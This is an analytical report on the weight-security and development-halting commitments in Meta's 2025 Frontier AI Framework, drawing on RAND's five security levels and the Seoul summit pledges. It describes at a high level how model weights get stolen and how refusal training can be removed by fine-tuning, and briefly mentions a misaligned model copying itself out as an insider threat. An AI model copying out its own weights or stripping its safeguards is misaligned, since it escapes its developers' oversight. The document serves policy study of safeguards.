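# Security commitments for critical-risk models in Meta's Frontier AI Framework

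## Why developers promise to protect model weights

The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) sets out how Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, would handle AI models capable of helping someone cause a catastrophe. Meta published it on 3 February 2025. For models it rated a "critical" risk, the highest rating, Meta promised to stop development and to protect the model from theft as far as was feasible and commercially practicable. In April 2026 Meta issued a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which provides for continuing development under mitigations instead of stopping. Other developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also made security pledges, and all of these pledges, including Meta's, concern the model's weights.

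Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and those of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day, fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

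Customers of a hosted model send questions to the developer's machines and get answers back without having access to the weights. This lets the developer screen questions and answers, limit the number of queries from one account, close the account, or quickly replace the model with a safer version. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't filter or monitor its use, and the developer can't recall the copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights retains that training, but the holder may be able to remove it by training the model further. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, write that the weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research spending.

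Security specialists call unauthorised copying of model weights exfiltration, whether an outsider, an employee or the model itself does it. RAND lists 38 ways to do it, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It counts at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about Meta's first LLaMA model and one from the French company Mistral. RAND still thinks weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are terabytes of numbers, which are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file.

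Open release, publishing the weights for anyone to download, removes the same server-side safeguards as theft and is just as irreversible. But a developer that releases openly can first test the model and judge the risk acceptable, and everyone receives it, including researchers looking for flaws. A thief takes that decision away from the developer and may do so in secret. Most of the sophisticated intrusions that RAND describes go on for years before anyone discovers them. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy has no value when anyone can download another. A promise to protect weights is therefore meaningful only for a model that the company has decided not to release openly.

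A promise to protect model weights is unusual coming from Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed, but in February 2023 Meta began releasing Llama, a family of models that outside developers could download and modify (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). When Meta signed an international safety pledge in May 2024, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said that "democratizing access to this technology is essential". Its policy on releasing weights has wavered since. In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of a new model, Muse Spark. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called this "a clean break" from Llama. Four months later Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to do the same for Muse Spark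 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

In its 2025 framework, Meta defended sharing model weights as a way for outsiders to examine a model, and said it intended to keep sharing them. But it also sorted models into three tiers of risk and allowed release only for the lowest, "moderate". Meta would keep a "high" risk model inside the company until mitigations reduced the risk, and would stop developing a "critical" risk model.

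A company that sells access to its models already has a commercial reason to guard the weights, so its public pledge is mostly about how well it will guard them. Meta first had to say which of its models it would keep secret. Its risk ratings are therefore very important, because if it rates a model too low and publishes the weights, no later security measure will help. A closed developer that makes the same mistake can still tighten its security, provided nobody has taken the weights in the meantime.

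### What the companies promised in Seoul

Meta wrote its framework to honour an earlier promise. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the sixteen. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

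Such a framework first had to set thresholds. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", which could include its home government. It would also explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

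The companies' commitments mention weight security twice. The current best practices they affirmed include investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also promised to explain how they would keep risks within their thresholds, by measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Because both passages refer to "unreleased" weights, Meta could sign without giving up any open releases. The companies did not define "robust" or specify which attackers the controls should withstand. Read strictly, the second passage commits a company only to describing its security plan and sets no minimum standard for that plan.

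The companies made a firmer commitment on halting. They would develop and deploy a model further only if they assessed that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigations, would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company applies this commitment to itself, using its own threshold and its own estimate of the risk. The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they said so publicly and gave reasons, and Meta changed its approach fourteen months after publishing its framework.

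Outsiders may not be able to check whether the companies keep these commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments recorded the companies' promise to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, except where details would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Details of weight security easily fall under that exception, since a full description of the defences would help someone trying to steal the weights. The companies said they would still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. They attached no penalty for breaking the commitments. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

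Most of the leading developers published a safety policy. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve developers had a published policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models. Eleven of the twelve policies covered weight security, but only eight included conditions for halting development. Meta's policy included both.

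### RAND's five security levels

"Robust" security has no clear meaning unless the attacker is specified. Measures that stop a bored teenager will not delay an intelligence service, and measures that stop an intelligence service cost far more. RAND's report, published within weeks of the Seoul summit, provides terms for describing these differences. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, money, time and access behind an operation. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a system needs to be likely to thwart the matching class of attacker.

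| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but much better access |
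| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the controls it estimates to be the minimum. The lists are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has all the controls from SL1 and SL2.

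At SL2, the organisation keeps its weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and requires physical security keys for sensitive logins. Many of the other SL2 measures are current good practice, applied without gaps. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 requires authorised staff to access the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. It also requires two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get through one of them.

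At SL4, RAND calls for the most critical protections to be built into hardware because it no longer considers software trustworthy enough for them. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. This works because the files are so large. Over a link capped at one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to get out. Another example is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the weights even while a chip is calculating with them. SL4 also raises the number of independent layers to four, and RAND expects these measures to noticeably reduce convenience and productivity.

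SL5 calls for eight layers of security and for storage on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Their opinions there ranged from the view that SL3 controls would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some thought limits on output speed were very useful, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. A promise to restrict access to a few people does not settle this disagreement if it gives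 no number.

RAND expects security teams to adapt its benchmarks for the levels, which it describes as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". So a developer that says it has reached SL3 might mean that it has put every listed control in place, or only that it believes its own, different controls would stop a criminal syndicate. The second claim is much harder for an outsider to check. Strength in one area also cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, excellent network security does little good if a forgotten second copy of the weights is stored on a less secure machine.

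The levels have not changed since 2024. RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgments and some appendix material. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions of the levels and the attackers, but relabelled the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research know-how. They describe the new scale as extending the old one rather than replacing it. The lists of controls may be more out of date than the definitions, since RAND scored the feasibility of each attack as it stood in 2024 and warned that some scores could change substantially.

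A separate non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to turn the top level into detailed requirements, and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds to an existing catalogue of US government security controls. It concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing shielded buildings and getting chip makers to design in new protections. The draft is at version 0.1 and leaves several large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also classes a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at that danger for later versions.

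## When Meta's 2025 framework says development must stop

Meta built its 2025 framework around preventing six disasters, which it calls catastrophic outcomes. Three involve hacking or large-scale fraud, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone could use an AI model to cause it. It then rated models by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario.

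| Rating | Meta's test | What Meta promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift (help) towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Keep the model unreleased and reduce the risk to moderate |
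| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a scenario | Release, with mitigations that depend on test results and the type of release |

A critical rating requires two findings. The first is that the model uniquely enables a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome, so that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The second concerns how Meta plans to make the model available. Meta might use it only internally and in its own products, share it with a few trusted partners, or publish it for anyone to download. The same model could therefore be rated critical under one of these plans but not another.

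Meta is inconsistent about whether the failure of mitigations is part of the definition of critical risk. In the table of thresholds, it is. In the text above the table, a model is critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario, and the failure of mitigations then determines whether development stops. In both versions, Meta has to stop development only if it finds both that the model would uniquely enable a scenario and that mitigations fail.

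Meta makes both findings itself. "Senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment of uplift, and a "leadership team" approves releases. Outside experts take part "where appropriate", but Meta gives them no vote. Meta did not name a responsible person or office until the 2026 framework.

### Why Meta starts from outcomes

Many developers set their thresholds by capability, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of virology. Meta objects that the same capability can do good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers, but also to people who repair it. A company that stopped developing every model with this skill would lose the benefit even when the model posed no catastrophic risk.

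Meta also argues that a capability alone rarely produces a catastrophe. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information. Each threat scenario describes one essential part of the path to disaster. If a model can't enable an attacker to complete that part, the attacker can't use it to cause the disaster, even if the model scores well on biology exams. By testing whole scenarios, Meta hopes to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to models that only have extensive knowledge.

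Outcomes also change less than technology does. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can become too easy within months, but a company will still want to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Starting from a short list of outcomes also lets Meta concentrate on the most urgent ones. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta's post announcing the framework, said the company wanted to maximise the benefits of its most advanced systems while guarding against the most serious risks.

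These are good reasons, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares some of them. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says an advantage of outcome-based thresholds is that they link models to the ultimate harm. It also notes that capability thresholds are the most common kind in biosafety and are easier to measure than thresholds stated directly in terms of risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta's score for describing in words the outcomes it would not tolerate was 75%, the highest of the twelve.

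### Stopping, pausing and re-rating

Meta says in two places that it "will stop development" of a critical model that it cannot mitigate. In the instructions beside the critical rating, it says instead that it "will pause development" if a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, while it investigates whether anything else still stands in the way of catastrophe. The investigation has four steps:

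- (a) Meta implements mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate levels, as far as possible.
- (b) It runs a threat modelling exercise, in which experts look for other barriers to the catastrophic outcome.
- (c) If there are other barriers, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework, repeats its assessments and assigns the model a rating again.
- (d) If there are none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

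The most natural way to reconcile "pause" and "stop" is that Meta pauses as soon as a model looks dangerous, and the pause becomes a stop if steps (a) to (c) fail. That would make the pause the earlier and broader promise. The stop is itself an indefinite pause, because step (d) lets development resume once Meta has "identified" adequate mitigations. The promise covers only the model in question, and Meta does not promise to delete that model or hold back a successor.

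The stop also can't cover everything that Meta calls development, which it defines as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) is also on Meta's list of mitigations, and step (c) requires new evaluations, so Meta has to continue some development to follow its own procedure. Meta doesn't say how much is allowed, or how to tell fine-tuning that makes a model safer from fine-tuning that also makes it more capable.

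Step (c) allows Meta to reclassify a critical-risk model as high-risk. Meta explains that carrying out a threat scenario doesn't always lead to the catastrophic outcome, because other obstacles may remain. If Meta finds such an obstacle, it updates the framework and the model "can move to the High threshold". The framework doesn't require Meta to stop developing high-risk models, so development can continue.

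Re-rating the model is reasonable if the barrier is real, but only the list of scenarios has changed, and the model can still do everything that made Meta pause. The framework also doesn't say what happens to the original scenario. A model is critical if it uniquely enables any one scenario that is potentially sufficient for catastrophe, so to re-rate it Meta must decide that the original scenario is no longer sufficient by itself. Outsiders could see a new scenario in the next published version, but they might not learn which model prompted it or what evidence Meta had for the barrier.

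### A model that finds zero-day flaws

Meta's cyber scenario TS.2.1 shows how the procedure would run. In it, a model automatically finds and exploits zero-day flaws, weaknesses the software maker doesn't yet know about, in popular, well-protected software. Human expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find such flaws. The model does it quickly, for much less than the service costs on the black market, or both.

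Suppose Meta plans to train a model and release it openly. Before training, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to track progress against. It then tests the first checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. For this scenario, Meta tests whether the model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real codebases. If the model does badly, Meta concludes that the danger is absent for now, continues training and keeps monitoring the model.

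If the model does well, testers run a second round to check whether it could enable the scenario itself. They try to give it the tools an attacker would use. If the model speeds up human hackers a great deal but can't do the whole job, Meta rates it high risk and keeps it inside the company. Meta rates it critical and pauses development if the model can do the whole job, the scenario wouldn't happen without it, and Meta sees no way to make an open release safe.

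Meta might next decide against open release. It could run the model on its own servers, filter requests and serve only vetted security firms. If it judged that these measures had reduced the risk to moderate, it could release the model in that form and end the pause.

The experts might instead find another barrier. The catastrophic outcome behind TS.2.1 requires attackers to exploit critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them, and the experts might conclude that software makers would usually patch them first. Meta could then write a new scenario about exploiting flaws before they are patched, and test the model on it. If the model failed, Meta could re-rate it as high and resume training, although the model could still find and exploit the flaws. If the model passed, it would stay critical while Meta looked for further barriers or better mitigations.

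Meta's promise to stop development applies only if there is no further barrier and no adequate mitigation, in which case Meta would have to leave the model as it was.

### How often one model could be essential

Read literally, Meta's test for critical risk applies only to a model with no substitute. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at finding zero-days, and attackers can use either. Each company can say that the scenario would occur without its own model, so neither model is critical. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's commitment to halt a score of 50%, tied for the highest with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They called the commitment clear but criticized "uniquely enable" for measuring risk against existing capabilities instead of absolute harm.

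Courts have faced this problem before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a worker employed at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, so each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause.

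Meta's other definitions make the problem worse. A model that can carry out the whole zero-day scenario but is no better than a rival's isn't critical, because it isn't unique. It isn't high either, since that rating covers only models that do *not* enable a scenario. The remaining rating is moderate, which requires that the model give no significant uplift. In the uplift studies that Meta describes, the comparison group already has "existing AI models", so a model that only matches its rivals might show no uplift. In that case, the definitions would allow Meta to publish the weights, though Meta may not have intended this and its reviewers could still choose a higher rating.

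The framework could arguably even stop covering a dangerous outcome once a rival's model made it possible. It covers only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody can yet bring them about with existing tools at the scale or cost described, and Meta reserves the right to remove outcomes that fail its criteria. The framework is also unclear about whether it covers models that only match the most advanced ones. Its introduction covers models that "match or exceed" them, but its appendix covers only those that exceed them.

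There is still a good case for comparing a model with what already exists. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one means losing its benefits and may prevent very little harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But it warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly describes how every new model can look safe compared with the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the accumulated increase.

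The result also depends on what Meta counts as available. A rival's model may be just as capable but have filters that stop most attackers. If Meta compares its model only with what attackers can actually use, an open release could be essential to a scenario even though several closed models have the same skills. The test would then be strict about open releases, where strictness matters most. If Meta compares raw capability, the same release would pass. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. They add that one model often can't fully replace another, because attackers may not know about the other model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage with both.

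In October 2025, *CWM* (2025) introduced Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code, and reported that it was within the moderate threshold, Meta's lowest risk rating. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating, which compared the model with three others that anyone could download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to meaningfully increase risk "beyond the current ecosystem baseline".

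So in practice Meta's baseline included existing AI. But Code World Model was also weak in absolute terms. It solved 10 of 40 professional hacking puzzles, took over none of 10 practice machines, and completed 1 of 12 tasks that required exploiting flaws in compiled programs. A fixed baseline could therefore have produced the same cyber rating. Meta did not face the harder case of rating a dangerous model that merely equals its rivals. In the 2026 framework, Meta changed the comparison for TS.2.1 to the cost or time needed "absent Frontier AI capabilities", which removes the ambiguity about the baseline for that scenario.

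### Judging without fixed tests

In 2025 Meta did not commit to a fixed set of evaluations or to numerical limits. It said that the science was too young to provide definitive measures of uplift, and that experts would weigh the evidence case by case. Fixed tests go out of date, and a company can train a model to do well on them without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. But without any numerical limit, two careful teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model was critical, without either breaking the rule. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in Seoul of thresholds that can be assessed.

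The only usable number in TS.2.1 is the month of work by human experts. Meta gives no figures for the other conditions, "significantly less" cost and a "short" time. It also doesn't specify the attacker's skill, though it does in most of its biological scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies this omission as a common weakness in company thresholds, because a model that is harmless when used by a novice may be dangerous when used by an expert, and companies that test only for novices will underestimate the risk.

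Meta's tests of Code World Model show how much discretion this leaves the company. Meta gave the model ten attempts at each hacking challenge, with fifteen minutes per attempt and only basic command-line and Python tools. It acknowledged that richer tools might have revealed more ability. It also did not test malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals or strengthen harmful skills. Meta assumed that the malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it was publishing the weights, so experts could retrain the model too. Meta said it intended to add such tests in future, but the 2025 framework did not require it to run them before release.

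Meta's vagueness was common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies they assessed at 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds. But they also faulted Meta for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining what safeguards would have to achieve. Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* introduced some numbers. For example, a 75% success rate on simple hacking challenges triggers harder tests, so a numerical limit was feasible at least for this early warning.

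### Who decides that a risk cannot be mitigated

Under the 2025 framework, Meta proposes the deployment context, chooses the mitigations and decides whether they are adequate, even though it has a strong reason to keep working on a model it has paid to train. Its examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking users by location and releasing in stages. Meta did not promise any outside review of a finding that the mitigations had worked.

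Meta can also change the context in which a model would be used. A model that would be critical if published might be manageable as a hosted service or, if that is still too dangerous, with access limited to a few employees. Because a company can almost always propose a narrower use, Meta must stop development only if it concludes that even the narrowest use it is willing to accept would be too dangerous, or if it refuses to narrow its plans.

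Some discretion is unavoidable, because Meta knows its models best and an outside reviewer would need deep access to them. However, Meta says that it weighs benefits against risks for models *below* the critical threshold, which implies that no expected benefit could justify continuing to develop a critical one. This makes the rating more important, because once Meta decides that mitigations are adequate, it can weigh the benefits again.

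Whether the mitigations are adequate for a model that stays inside the company depends partly on security. When Meta tests mitigations on models it doesn't plan to release, it considers the smaller number of people with access and the measures that keep everyone else out. Strong protection for the weights can therefore help justify continued development, but if Meta overestimates that protection, it could continue when it should have stopped under its own rule.

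## What Meta's 2025 security clause requires

The 2025 framework contains one sentence on protecting a critical-risk model from theft. It appears in the table of risk thresholds, alongside equivalent sentences for high and moderate risk.

| Rating | Who may have access | Protection | Limit on the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" | Protections against "hacking or exfiltration" | "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
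| High | "limited to a core research team" | The same | None |
| Moderate | Not stated | Depends on "the release strategy" | Not stated |

Meta says elsewhere in the framework that it "will" implement the measures in this table, so the sentence is a promise, not just a description of good practice. Meta revised the framework on 14 July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Meta kept all three security sentences as METR (2025) had quoted them in March.

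### Who may have access

Meta doesn't say how many people count as "a small number" or what they must be expert in. Most people would call fifty a small number but not five thousand, and between those figures nobody could say whether Meta had kept its commitment. It is also unclear whether server administrators count towards the total, since they can often copy a file without knowing much about AI.

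What the clause requires also depends on the meaning of "access." If it means any use of the model, Meta would break its promise by putting a critical-risk model into an assistant for all its engineers. If it means only the ability to copy the weights, Meta could let every employee query the model as long as only a few could copy the weights.

The limit on access is still the firmest part of the sentence. The feasibility qualifier follows the security protections and most naturally applies only to them, so Meta gave itself no exception to the access limit. But outsiders would rarely learn that Meta had exceeded the limit, because access lists are internal records. It would probably come to light only through an employee, a leaked document or a product announcement that revealed wide internal use. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for how precisely it defined its measures against theft,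 noting that Meta explains neither how it would keep access limited nor what the protections include.

### Preventing theft

"Hacking or exfiltration" covers both outside attackers and dishonest employees. Read broadly, it also covers a model that copies itself, but Meta probably didn't have that in mind, because the framework deals only with people misusing AI, as the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) points out.

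The phrase "to prevent" is harder to interpret. Meta might be promising a result, in which case any theft of a critical model would be a breach. Or it might be promising protections intended to prevent theft, in which case neither a theft nor years without one would prove whether Meta had kept its promise. The second reading is more natural, since people speak of locks "to prevent burglary" without guaranteeing that no burglar will succeed. On that reading, only missing or token protection would be a clear breach.

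Outsiders could learn of a theft if the weights appeared online or the thief boasted about it, but a state that stole them would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Even after a public theft, outsiders would need to know what defences Meta had in place before they could say it had breached the clause.

### Feasible and practicable

Taken alone, "technically feasible" would require Meta to use every protection that works, however expensive or inconvenient. Meta could leave out only what nobody knows how to build, such as the complete set of defences that RAND judged unachievable in 2024. Outsiders could help judge what is feasible, because RAND and others publish lists of controls and security engineers know which ones exist, but they couldn't see which ones Meta had installed.

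"Commercially practicable" lowers the standard by an unknown amount, because Meta doesn't say whether it means a cost the company could survive, one its competitors also pay, or one that makes business sense. Lawyers often see similar phrases in contracts. In *'Best Efforts,' 'Commercially Reasonable' and Other Terms No One Understands*, Esposito and Kaufman (2016) write that companies sometimes choose such terms for strategic reasons, but more often because they lack the time to settle the details or can't agree on them, and that expensive disputes often follow.

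Courts have interpreted a related phrase, "commercially reasonable". In a case described by Thomson Reuters, a contract required a company to use "commercially reasonable" discretion. The company stood to lose at most $142,000 but demanded that its partner put up a $2.1 million letter of credit. The court found that the demand broke the contract because it was out of proportion to the possible loss. By the same reasoning, Meta would have little excuse for weak security, because even a very expensive defence could be proportionate to a catastrophe. However, Meta wrote "practicable", which may require only what a business can bear. The court also had figures for both sides' losses, whereas only Meta knows what its security would cost.

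Meta's promise to stop developing a critical model should also make the model cheaper to protect. Strict controls slow researchers down, which costs a company most when many of them are working on the model. If nobody is training or selling the model, Meta could keep it on an isolated system and let a few people study it there. Cost would better justify weaker security if Meta expected to resume development soon and wanted to keep the model on the same machines as its other work.

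To show that Meta breached this part of the clause, someone would have to identify a protection that was available and affordable but that Meta decided not to use. They would need Meta's internal security and budget records.

### Why the high-risk wording is firmer

Meta promises to protect high-risk models against hacking and exfiltration, without any qualifier. For critical models, which are more dangerous, it adds the two limits. On a literal reading, if Meta raised a model's rating from high to critical, fewer people could have access to it, but Meta would have an excuse to protect it less well.

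Meta may have been candid about the limits of its security. The most capable intelligence agencies would badly want a critical model, and no company can honestly promise to keep them out. Other companies made similar admissions. METR quotes Microsoft's framework, in which the company promises that security for high-risk models will protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", but says that "further work and investment are needed" before security practices can be effective for critical models. Google DeepMind recommended its strictest level of security for models that can automate AI research, but emphasised that the whole field would have to adopt it. Candour explains the phrase "technically feasible" well, but a company that only wanted to admit that some attackers are too strong would have no need to add "commercially practicable".

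Those words fit better with an exemption for cost, since a critical model would need the strongest protections, which are the most expensive. But if Meta mainly wanted to save money, it should have put the exemption in the high-risk row too. More models are likely to reach that rating, and Meta can keep developing them, so security requirements would hinder more work.

Loose drafting could also plausibly explain the mismatch, since Meta used "stop" and "pause" just as loosely in the same table. But Meta had five months to notice the mismatch before its July revision and left it in.

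The two rows can also be read as consistent. The qualifier may mean that a critical model must get as much protection as is feasible and practicable, while a high-risk model must get only some. Meta would then be stricter about critical models in both access and security. This is probably what Meta meant, since it has no reason to want weaker security for its most dangerous model. Cost still limits the commitment on this reading, because Meta has to provide only as much protection as it considers commercially practicable.

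### Reactions in February 2025

Most early coverage focused on the news that Meta might withhold a model. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* quoted the security sentence in full without questioning the qualifier. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* quoted the qualifier for critical models and described the high-risk tier without it, but did not comment on the difference.

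9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have 'catastrophic outcomes'* italicized the qualifier and said that Meta "frankly admits" its measures may not be sufficient. Meta did not write that, but it follows from a promise to protect models only as far as is feasible. The article treated the problem as one of ability and didn't discuss whether Meta might be able to protect a model but decide that doing so cost too much.

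On AI safety forums, one reader argued that "commercially practicable" turned the clause into a statement that Meta would protect the model when that suited its interests, but thought it was good that Meta had stated the intention publicly. That reading goes a little too far, because a company can find a measure practicable and still dislike paying for it. But without a definition or an outside judge, the difference may not matter much. Another forum analysis found Meta's examples of mitigations, such as misuse filters, unpromising. None of them stops anyone from stealing weights. Other readers were more positive, and one said the commitment was stronger than they had expected from Meta.

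The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but objected that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its safety promises. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), which tracked companies' progress on the Seoul commitments, listed Meta among the majority of companies that had not fully met them.

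### When the promise starts and stops

Meta can't rate a model until it can be tested, and by then the weights exist. It typically repeats its first tests near the end of training, so a worrying result might come only when the model is almost finished. Even then, the model has no final rating until the second round of tests is over and senior staff have approved the assessment. Meta doesn't say how it protects unrated models. Someone who copied the weights before the final rating would still have them, whatever Meta did afterwards.

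Meta also sets no deadline for introducing the protections after it rates a model critical. It could reduce the number of people with access within a day, but other measures take much longer, such as the hardware RAND recommends for limiting how fast data can leave a storage system. A company that wants such protections for a critical model therefore has to start building them before it knows it has one.

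When Meta expects a model to significantly exceed the current frontier, it runs a threat modelling exercise before training. It could use the same forecast to raise security early, but the framework doesn't require this. In the passage METR quotes from OpenAI's framework at the time, OpenAI promised to harden its security if a model reached high risk or if OpenAI forecast that it would. Amazon, like Meta, promised to act only after determining that a model was over the threshold.

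The promise can also end while the weights are still dangerous, because Meta rates a model's risk according to how it plans to deploy the model. For example, Meta might bring the risk of the model that finds zero-day flaws down to moderate by filtering requests and serving only vetted security firms. The moderate row of the table would then apply, and Meta would promise only that security will depend on the release strategy. But anyone who stole the weights could use the model without the filters or customer checks, much as if Meta had released it openly.

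Meta might well protect such a model strongly, but nothing in the table commits it to do so. Outsiders would also struggle to follow these changes, because Meta didn't promise to announce when it rates a model critical or lowers the rating.

### What Meta left out, and the case for brevity

Meta doesn't name any specific controls, such as encryption or a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. It doesn't say which attackers its protections should withstand, and it doesn't refer to any outside standard, although RAND had published its five security levels eight months earlier. It also doesn't promise an audit or commit to reporting a theft.

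There are good reasons to keep such a clause short. Security controls go out of date, so a company that lists them in a public policy may still be following the list after attackers have changed their methods. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind gave this reason for not specifying its own controls, which it expected to "evolve substantially". A detailed description of the defences also helps attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that even giving outside evaluators high-level information about a company's security architecture carries some risk. No company can promise perfect security, so a longer clause might only add promises that the company couldn't keep.

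These reasons justify leaving out a list of controls, but not leaving out which attackers the controls are meant to stop. Microsoft named the groups it meant to stop without saying how it would stop them, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks its signatories to do the same. A company that names the attackers can replace old defences and keep the same goal. Naming them also makes the promise easier to keep, because a company can aim to stop criminal gangs without promising to stop every intelligence agency.

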